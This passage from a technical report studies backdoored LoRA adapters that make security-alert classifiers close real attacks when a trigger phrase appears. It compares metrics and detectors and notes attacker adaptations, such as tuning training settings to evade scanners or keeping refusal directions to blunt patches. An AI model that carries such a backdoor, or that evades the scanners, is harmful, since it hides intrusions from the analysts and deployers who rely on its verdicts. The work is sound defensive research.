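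*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes the same problem in medicine. A model that predicts disease risk can be calibrated for the whole population but badly wrong for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall calibration much.

Opposite errors can also cancel each other out in larger groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, made a test set of 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters. The model's probabilities were too high in one cluster, too low in another and correct in the third, but a standard calibration chart looked nearly perfect. To find such groups, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimate the average error around each input:

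δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x]

Here f(X) is the model's probability for an outcome, and Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A negative δ means the probability is too high. The method learns which inputs have similar errors and averages Y − f(X) over close neighbours. On the three clusters, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true values. Across 12 language models and four benchmarks, hidden groups of this kind were common but not universal.

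The method would probably struggle with a rare trigger. It needs labelled examples that contain the trigger, and it discourages very small neighbourhoods so that random noise doesn't look like a pattern. Twenty triggered alerts in 10,000 might therefore blend in with the ordinary alerts around them.

Another option is to check each group separately. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many groups at once. A measure defined in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) becomes, for simple yes-or-no groups,

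max over groups g of | E[(Y − h(X)) · g(X)] |

where h(X) is the predicted probability and g(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. If the 20 triggered alerts are one group, their score is again 0.002, because the average still runs over all 10,000 predictions. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) deals with this by also reporting MaxECE, which calculates the ECE within each group and takes the worst. The triggered alerts then score 0.99.

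However, a group of two alerts can score very badly by chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) also uses the worst group but accounts for the noise in each group's result. With either measure, somebody has to list the groups in advance. A company can list users, log sources and attack types, but it can't list a trigger nobody has thought of.

### Brier score, log loss and risk–coverage curves

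The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the probability of "malicious" and y_i is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Missing an attack with 60% confidence in "benign" adds 0.36 to the sum, and missing it with 99% confidence adds 0.98. Unlike ECE, the score also reflects how well the model separates attacks from harmless alerts. The uninformative model described earlier, which calls every alert benign with 65% confidence, has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.23. Giving every alert a probability of 50% scores 0.25. In Canale's simulation, the stated confidences of the commercial models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so one of them did no better than that.

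A high Brier score can also mean that the alerts are hard to classify. Gopalan and Hu explain this by splitting the expected score into two parts:

E[(y − p)²] = E[(p − p\*)²] + E[(y − p\*)²]

where p\* is the true probability of an attack given everything in the alert. The first part is the model's error. The second is unavoidable uncertainty, and a tester who sees only outcomes can't tell the two apart. But the second part is the same for any model on the same inputs, so it cancels out when the tester subtracts the clean adapter's expected score from the suspect adapter's. The remainder is the difference between their errors.

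Log loss is the cross-entropy loss that training reduces, −ln p, averaged over the test set. It has no upper limit, so it is more sensitive to extreme confidence than the Brier score, whose penalty never exceeds 1. The log loss penalty for missing an attack is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. This sensitivity makes log loss useful for comparing two backdoors that both flip every label. It also makes log loss sensitive to labeling errors in the test set, since one harmless alert wrongly marked as an attack looks the same as a very confident miss.

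A risk–coverage curve more closely reflects how an automatic system works. The tester ranks the verdicts by confidence and works down the list. Coverage is the share of alerts handled automatically so far, and risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. For triage, it makes sense to rank only the "benign" verdicts, since these close alerts.

Suppose a clean adapter closes 4,980 of 10,000 alerts, including 25 attacks, so the risk is 0.5%. The suspect adapter closes the same alerts plus 20 triggered attacks, and the risk rises to 0.9%. If the triggered alerts have the highest confidence, the effect is much clearer at the start of the curve, because 20 of the 100 most confident verdicts are wrong. If their confidence is similar to that of thousands of correct verdicts, the curve barely changes. Some researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, but this averaging loses most of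 the curve's useful detail.

All three measures share ECE's weakness when the tester calculates them over a large mixed test set. The 20 confident errors add about 0.002 to the Brier score and 0.009 to the log loss. If the trigger is absent from the test set, they add nothing. Calculating the measures separately for triggered attacks keeps the other examples from diluting these errors, but it only works if the test set contains the trigger.

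An average measure can stay good while behaviour at the threshold gets worse, as happened in Canale's work on malware detection. A detector trained on three months of files kept an AUC of at least 0.9986 over the next eleven months. (AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.) But Canale had set the threshold to give false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files, and in two of those months the rate rose to 0.35% and 0.62%.

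### Measuring what the system does

To measure damage at the decision level, the tester runs the same events through the whole triage system once with each adapter, keeping every rule and threshold the same. Some models need repeated runs because their answers vary. In Canale's tests with random sampling turned off, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite gave identical verdicts on all 169 alerts when he repeated a run, but Gemini 4's answers sometimes changed.

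The most direct measure is the share of detected attack cases that triage loses. If D is the number of attack cases that earlier stages detected, the lost-case rate is

L = (1/D) Σ_cases Π_alerts x

where x is 1 if the system closed the alert and 0 if it left it open. The product for a case is 1 only if the system closed every alert about it. The damage is the suspect adapter's L minus the clean adapter's. Canale's counts show why the unit matters, since Gemini 4 once closed 109 alerts about attacks without losing a single case.

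Recall within an alert budget takes analysts' limited time into account. The tester ranks alerts by how suspicious they look and sends them to analysts until the false positives reach a daily limit B:

R@B = the largest share of attack cases found with at most B false positives a day

In Canale's simulation, simple detection rules found 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. Within a budget of 100 alerts, they found only 1% of attacks. A backdoored adapter lowers R@B by pushing alerts that contain its trigger down the ranking, and an adapter that raises many false alarms lowers it by using up the budget.

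The tester has to fix the cut-off before seeing the test results. A cut-off chosen on data that include the triggered attacks may partly correct for the backdoor, a correction that a real deployer couldn't make. Canale set thresholds on three simulated worlds and tested them on seven others. His better systems averaged between 8.7 and 11 false positives a day against a limit of ten, but each exceeded the limit in two to four of the seven worlds.

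Tied scores can also distort the measurement. If a model gives 200 alerts a confidence of 0.9, their order is arbitrary, and a lucky order can make the system look better. Canale therefore kept or dropped each group of tied alerts as a whole, which lowered the result for one set of rules by 8 points. Adapters that write the same confidence in every answer would be especially prone to this problem.

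Delay to detection matters when a wrong verdict slows a response without preventing it. For each attack case,

delay = time of the first alert that reaches an analyst − time of the attack's first event

The average detection delay can be misleading because it leaves out attacks that analysts miss. Suppose that with the clean adapter, analysts detect three attacks after 10 minutes, 20 minutes and 10 hours. With the suspect adapter, they detect the first two just as quickly but miss the third, and the median delay falls from 20 minutes to 15. The fast median for Canale's automatic responses likewise left out many attacks that human reviewers contained. A fairer measure is the share of attacks that analysts detect within an hour, or within a day, counting missed attacks in the total.

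Expected cost combines these results:

expected cost = C_lost × lost cases + C_review × alerts reviewed + C_hour × hours of delay

In a hypothetical year, the clean adapter loses one case and sends 3,000 alerts to analysts, while the suspect adapter loses three and sends 2,900. If each review costs $50 and each lost case $100,000, ignoring delay, the clean adapter costs $250,000 and the suspect one $445,000. But if a lost case cost less than $2,500, the suspect adapter would look cheaper, because its 100 fewer reviews save $5,000. A total cost is therefore hard to judge without the counts and prices used to calculate it.

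The same costs imply a closing threshold. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone for whom carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one costs 0.9. This person should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 10%. In triage, closing an alert that has probability p of being an attack costs p × C_lost on average. If analysts always recognise an attack, closing is cheaper when

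p < C_review / C_lost

A 98% closing threshold is therefore correct if a missed attack costs 50 times as much as a review. Khanna and colleagues estimate that a review takes about an hour, so a missed attack would cost as much as 50 hours of an analyst's time. This seems low for a serious intrusion, although many missed attacks would fail anyway. The rule also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so it gives no protection against a trigger that makes p far too small.

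### How much a test can rule out

If a tester runs 60 triggered attacks and the adapter makes no high-confidence errors, the true rate could still be about 5%. The upper 95% bound is the error rate p at which 60 clean results in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 4.9%

For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of inputs. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 inputs without an error, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

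Large effects can be detected with fewer inputs. In the invented test with 60 inputs, the 95% intervals for the high-confidence error rate are about 80% to 96% for the suspect adapter and 0.04% to 9% for the clean one. Chance in the choice of inputs can't plausibly explain that gap. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take roughly 430 inputs per adapter if the tester used different inputs for each. Using the same inputs for both can reduce that number.

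These calculations treat the inputs as independent. If the 60 alerts are small variations on 12 attacks, they may provide little more information than 12 independent alerts, and an error-free result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 22%. Samples at the decision level are often this small. For example, Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 cases in Canale's simulation, which is compatible with a loss rate of up to 11%.

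Testing many possible triggers can make a clean adapter look manipulated. Suppose a clean adapter misses 5% of attacks whatever phrase the tester adds, and the tester tries 42 phrases on 60 attacks each. If the results are independent, there is about a 72% chance that at least one phrase will appear to cause seven or more misses, more than twice the expected three. Testers can reduce the risk of a false alarm by running a clean adapter on the same phrases for comparison and by retesting the most suspicious phrase on new attacks.

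No sample can put a limit on the error rate for a trigger it doesn't contain. Let f be the share of inputs with the trigger, e₀ the error rate without it and e₁ the error rate with it. The overall error rate is

(1 − f) × e₀ + f × e₁

A test on 10,000 malicious inputs without the trigger can show that e₀ is below 0.03%, but e₁ could still be 100%. A small f is not reassuring, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. As *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out, a backdoored model's ordinary answers contain no hint of the trigger phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

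### What to report

A useful report of such a test would include:

- the base model, the adapter's settings, and how the training of the clean and suspect adapters differed
- the number of training runs, with results for each, and any rules for leaving adapters out
- miss rates for both adapters on the same attacks, with and without the trigger
- results for attack types absent from training, and for unrelated phrases in place of the trigger
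- the treatment of unreadable output
- the source of the confidence figure, and the high-confidence error rate at the real closing threshold and a few others
- the share of harmless alerts that each adapter closes
- lost cases, recall within the alert budget, delay to detection and expected cost, with the prices used
- the number of independent attacks, with a 95% interval for each main result
- the triggers tested, with a plain statement that the results don't cover others

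## Which checks find a manipulated adapter or limit the harm?

Some scanners find nearly all the backdoored adapters in their developers' own tests. They can fail when the trigger, the base model or the attacker's training settings change, so a deployer also needs safeguards that still work when a scan misses a backdoor.

### Trying phrases on known attacks

Lelle built two detectors. The first runs the adapter on malicious inputs with extra text. The tester writes a list of candidate phrases, puts each one in front of every input, and records r_p, the share of inputs that the adapter labels benign when phrase p is present. With m phrases, two statistics summarise the results:

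mean attack rate = (1/m) Σ r_p

outlier gap = (largest r_p) − (mean attack rate)

A large gap between the best phrase and the average means one phrase works much better than the rest. A high average suggests a broad backdoor that many phrases activate. On the adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the best phrase flipped every injection and the average phrase flipped 30%, a gap of 70 percentage points. On a clean adapter, the best phrase flipped 2% and the average was close to zero.

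Lelle calibrated the detector on 34 Qwen 1.5B adapters, four of them clean and 30 trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. He set the cut-off for each statistic at the highest score among the clean adapters. The full list had 21 phrases: the trigger, five other RFC references, five references to other technical standards, five rare phrases and five claims of authority.

| Phrases tried | Caught by outlier gap | Caught by mean attack rate |
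|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the exact trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC reference | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The tester doesn't need the exact trigger, because other RFC references also activate these backdoors. Even when the list had no RFC references, the detector caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. All the adapters it missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples in their training data, and their backdoors were fairly weak.

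Strong backdoors can also go undetected. The adapters trained on the sentence about an administrator's authorisation let through 67% to 90% of triggered injections. When the list omitted that sentence and its variants, their gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter's was 0.029, so the gap did not distinguish them from the clean adapter. The mean attack rate was above its cut-off of 0.008 for two of the three and at the cut-off for the third.

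### What four clean adapters can establish

The absence of false positives means little because Lelle set the cut-offs on the same four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same training recipe would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four and raising a false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 clean adapters, and reducing it to 1% would take 99.

One such false alarm occurred in the administrator experiment, where the clean adapter had a gap of 0.031 on the full list of 45 phrases, above the 0.025 cut-off. A single phrase that flips two injections out of 60 is enough to produce a gap of about that size, and this is more likely to happen by chance with a longer list.

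The cut-offs also depend on how the clean adapters react to added text. These adapters missed several injections without an added phrase but almost none with one, so their mean attack rates stayed near zero. An alert classifier with no backdoor could still miss 10% of attacks whatever phrase the tester adds. Its mean attack rate would then be 0.10, more than ten times the cut-off, and its deployer would need new cut-offs from clean adapters trained for the same job.

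Lelle found that the original cut-offs flagged all nine poisoned adapters and neither of the two clean ones on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B. This is encouraging, but the task and test prompts were the same as before.

Testing 21 phrases on 60 inputs takes only 1,260 short runs. Choosing the phrases is harder, and a computer search could help. Lelle tried one that starts with random tokens and keeps changes that push the scores towards BENIGN. It separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, a result that has a 5% probability by luck alone. Each poisoned adapter had 15 poisoned examples in its training data. Earlier adapters with that number had an average attack success rate of only 31%, so this may have been a harder test than Lelle suggests by calling the adapters saturated.

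STRIP, an older method, failed on the same six adapters. It adds random harmless text to a triggered input and treats an unusually stable verdict as a sign of a backdoor. The clean adapters consistently answered INJECTION, while the poisoned adapters' verdicts were less stable, so STRIP ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one.

### Reading the weights

Lelle's second detector never runs the model. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, it computes the update BA and measures the typical size of an entry:

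size = ‖BA‖ / √(d_in × d_out)

Here ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, so it rises when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. The calculation takes under a second on an ordinary processor and needs no list of phrases.

On the same 34 adapters, every poisoned adapter, including those the phrase test had missed, scored higher than all four clean ones. But the margin was narrow. The clean scores ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the lowest poisoned score was 1.062, so the gap between the groups was only about a third of the spread among the clean scores.

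An adapter with five poisoned examples scored 1.101, well above the cut-off, although its backdoor never worked. The score may rise because some training examples conflict with the rest, rather than because of the backdoor itself. If so, a clean adapter trained on carelessly labelled alerts could look suspicious too. Lelle's clean adapters all used the same data and settings, so the experiment can't rule this out.

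The detector also did not transfer to other base models. In the table, an AUC of 1 means every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of sizes | AUC, average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

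On the 7B model, the random seed affected the score more than the poison did. Poisoning raised the average score by about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations on the 1.5B model. Weak backdoors in some of the 19 poisoned adapters don't explain the failure, because the three with 15 poisoned examples had backdoors that worked at least 92% of the time and still had the same average score as the clean adapters. The best of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried caught only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

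On Llama, the average size perfectly separated manipulated adapters from clean ones, but this is weak evidence because there were only three adapters in each group and many statistics were tried. The cut-off for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, flagging no adapters at rank 8 and all of them, including the clean ones, at rank 32. To use this detector, a deployer has to train clean adapters with the same rank and base model as the adapter being checked, and it may still not work.

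### Scanners trained on many adapters

Other researchers train a classifier to recognise backdoored weights. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters covering several tasks, base models and kinds of trigger. Its classifier was 99% accurate on adapters for classification tasks and 100% on adapters for text generation. It also recognised backdoors from attack methods that were not in its training data.

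*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler scanner. It reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of the four kinds of attention matrix, and classifies the adapter using logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups. The scanner classified every test adapter correctly on three base models with two to three billion weights.

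This result is surprising given Lelle's, where attention matrices changed less than feed-forward ones and measures of how much the update concentrates in a few directions did little better than chance. The findings may be compatible, because twenty numbers together can reveal a pattern that no single number shows. Training may also have changed one set of poisoned adapters more strongly than the other. Running both detectors on the same adapters would help settle this.

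Even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 adapters, of which 100 have backdoors, and the scanner correctly classifies 99% of each kind. It flags 99 backdoored adapters and 999 clean ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. A deployer who can easily choose another adapter may not mind a false alarm, but a hub that removes everything its scanner flags would anger many honest producers.

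### When the attacker adapts

An adapter's producer can run any public scanner before publishing and discard the versions it flags. Lelle didn't test against attackers who try to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues did, using random noise and four standard methods for fooling classifiers, and report that their scanner still worked.

Other detectors have done worse. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that an attacker could make backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons just by changing ordinary training settings. One weight-based detector's detection rate fell from 100% to zero on a hate-speech task. They fully trained small RoBERTa classifiers without LoRA, but a scanner trained on typical adapters could have the same weakness.

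A deployer can make it harder for a producer to tune an adapter to pass the test by keeping the phrase list and the clean comparison adapters private, although common phrases would still be easy to guess.

### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

Some defences try to disable whatever backdoor an adapter may contain. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, do this by steering the model back towards its original refusal behaviour. They run the base model on harmful and harmless prompts and subtract the average internal activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. The result is a direction for each layer that roughly represents refusal. They repeat the calculation with the adapter loaded. While the model runs, they change the activations h in the last eight layers:

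h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's direction that is perpendicular to b, both scaled to length 1. The patch changes neither the base model's weights nor the adapter's, and it takes less than 20 seconds to prepare.

Huo and colleagues tested five backdoors that make a model answer requests it should refuse. The table shows average attack success before and after the patch, on adapters trained for mathematics and for commonsense questions.

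| Base model | Mathematics adapters | Commonsense adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 73.5% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 78.6% → 71.1% |

The patch reduced ordinary performance only slightly. On Llama 3 8B, mathematics accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3%. But more than a third of the attacks still worked in every case, and the patch barely helped on Mistral's commonsense adapters. It was also much less effective when the attacker trained the adapter to keep the base model's refusal directions. In that test on Llama 3 8B, average attack success after patching was 62%, compared with 35% for attackers who hadn't adapted.

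The patch's value for an alert classifier is unproven. A classifier doesn't refuse anything when it labels an attack malicious, so restoring refusal may have no effect on the backdoor. The patch also adds the same vectors for every input, which might move all verdicts towards one label. Someone could try replacing the refusal direction with one that separates malicious alerts from harmless ones, but that would be a new method and would need its own tests.

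Further training on clean data did not reduce attack success in the same experiments. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate was 76.8% before this training and 78.4% after.

Sun and colleagues had more success with fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with clean pretrained ones and then trains the result on clean data. It cut attack success from 100% to 7.2%, some of which may be ordinary errors, and left clean accuracy at 96.1%. The blending weakens the backdoor directly, much as merging with a clean adapter can, and the training then restores performance on the task. This requires labelled data, and a deployer with enough of it could train its own adapter instead.

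*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success of about 1% and clean accuracy of about 99% after teaching a model some extra data and then making it unlearn that data. To detect backdoors, the method gives the model examples with a new, artificial trigger and compares its loss with a clean model's, because a model that already has a backdoor should fit these examples more easily. This step requires a clean reference model, although the paper presents the method as not needing one. The work concerns models that write harmful or false text, so it faces the same doubt as LoRA-Patch when the output is a one-word verdict.

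### Checking one verdict at a time

A deployer can also look for suspicious verdicts instead of suspicious adapters. ConfGuard's rule needs a long run of confident tokens, so it can't judge a one-word answer. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) works without such a run, but it needs a small set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally.

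The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted input and the loss on the new input, using the model's own verdict as the label. If the model handles the new input the way it handles the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together:

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

A low score suggests that something unusual, such as a backdoor, produced the verdict. In tests on language models, the method detected several kinds of backdoor with an AUC of at least 0.98, including some disguised to evade detectors that read internal activations.

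If the scores for ordinary and triggered alerts follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 would let a deployer catch about 72% of triggered alerts while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. For a company that closes 1,000 alerts a day, that would mean about ten extra reviews daily. The method needs much more computation than a normal verdict, because every alert has to pass through many copies of the model. It also flags unfamiliar inputs that contain no trigger, which could be useful in security but would add to the reviews.

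### Training one's own adapter

A company that trains its own adapter no longer has to trust an unknown producer. Training takes little computing, but labelling the data can take a lot of analyst time. Khanna and colleagues estimate about an hour per detection. At that rate, one analyst would need about 14 weeks to label 546 alerts, the number of training prompts Lelle had. Using analysts' past decisions as labels would reduce this time, provided those decisions were right.

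Poisoned training data and a backdoored base model remain possible, but an outsider who adds a few bad examples to the training data has far less control over an adapter than its producer does.

### Asking a second model

Another safeguard is to close an alert only when two models independently call it benign. If the first has a backdoor, the attack gets through only when the second makes the same mistake, so the safeguard depends on how well a second model without the backdoor recognises the attack. Judging by the unpoisoned models in the earlier experiments, a second model would have caught almost every triggered prompt injection but fewer than half of the vulnerable functions.

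The two models should have different base models, training data and suppliers. If they share a poisoned dataset or a backdoored base model, both may respond to the trigger. An attacker can also look for attacks that ordinary models tend to miss, and training the two models independently doesn't prevent that.

The second model must run on every alert the first model would close, and analysts must review the disagreements. Suppose the first model would close 1,000 alerts a day, 20 of them triggered attacks. If the second model flags 5% of the harmless alerts and 80% of the attacks, analysts have 49 harmless alerts and 16 attacks to review each day. A phrase that keeps appearing in the disagreements would also give them a clue to the trigger.

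### Reviewing a random share of closed alerts

The simplest safeguard assumes nothing about the trigger or the model. The company picks a random share s of the automatically closed alerts and has analysts check them. If the backdoor has suppressed n alerts, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

For a 5% review and 20 suppressed alerts, that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Share reviewed | 1 suppressed alert | 3 | 20 | 100 |
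|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 88% | over 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 99% | over 99% |

Random review works well against a backdoor that someone uses repeatedly, but it often misses a single quiet intrusion. If reviewers check a random 5% of alerts, an attacker who needs to suppress only three would escape detection 86% of the time.

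Analysts also have to recognise the attack. The miss rates in Bono's trial were 46% with a wrong verdict in view and 17% without. At those rates, the 64% chance falls to 42% if analysts see the verdict and 57% if they don't. The company should therefore hide the verdict and mix the sampled alerts with ordinary open ones, so that analysts can't tell which alerts the model has closed.

Reviewing 5% of 1,000 closed alerts a day means 50 reviews. At an hour each, these would occupy more than six analysts, though many alerts probably take less time. A company can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where an intrusion would do the most damage, such as on servers that control user accounts, and less elsewhere. Every closed alert still needs some chance of being selected, because otherwise an attacker could learn which alerts nobody checks.

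The same reviews detect ordinary failures. In the week when 9.2% of the detections that Khanna and colleagues' system closed were malicious, a random sample of 50 would have contained an average of 4.6 malicious ones, compared with one at their 2% target. A company reviewing such a sample every day would probably have noticed the problem within the week.

Random review may find a suppressed alert only after the intruder has done some damage. But an analyst who finds one can take the adapter out of service and search the other closed alerts for the same user, file name or phrase, which can expose the rest of the attack.
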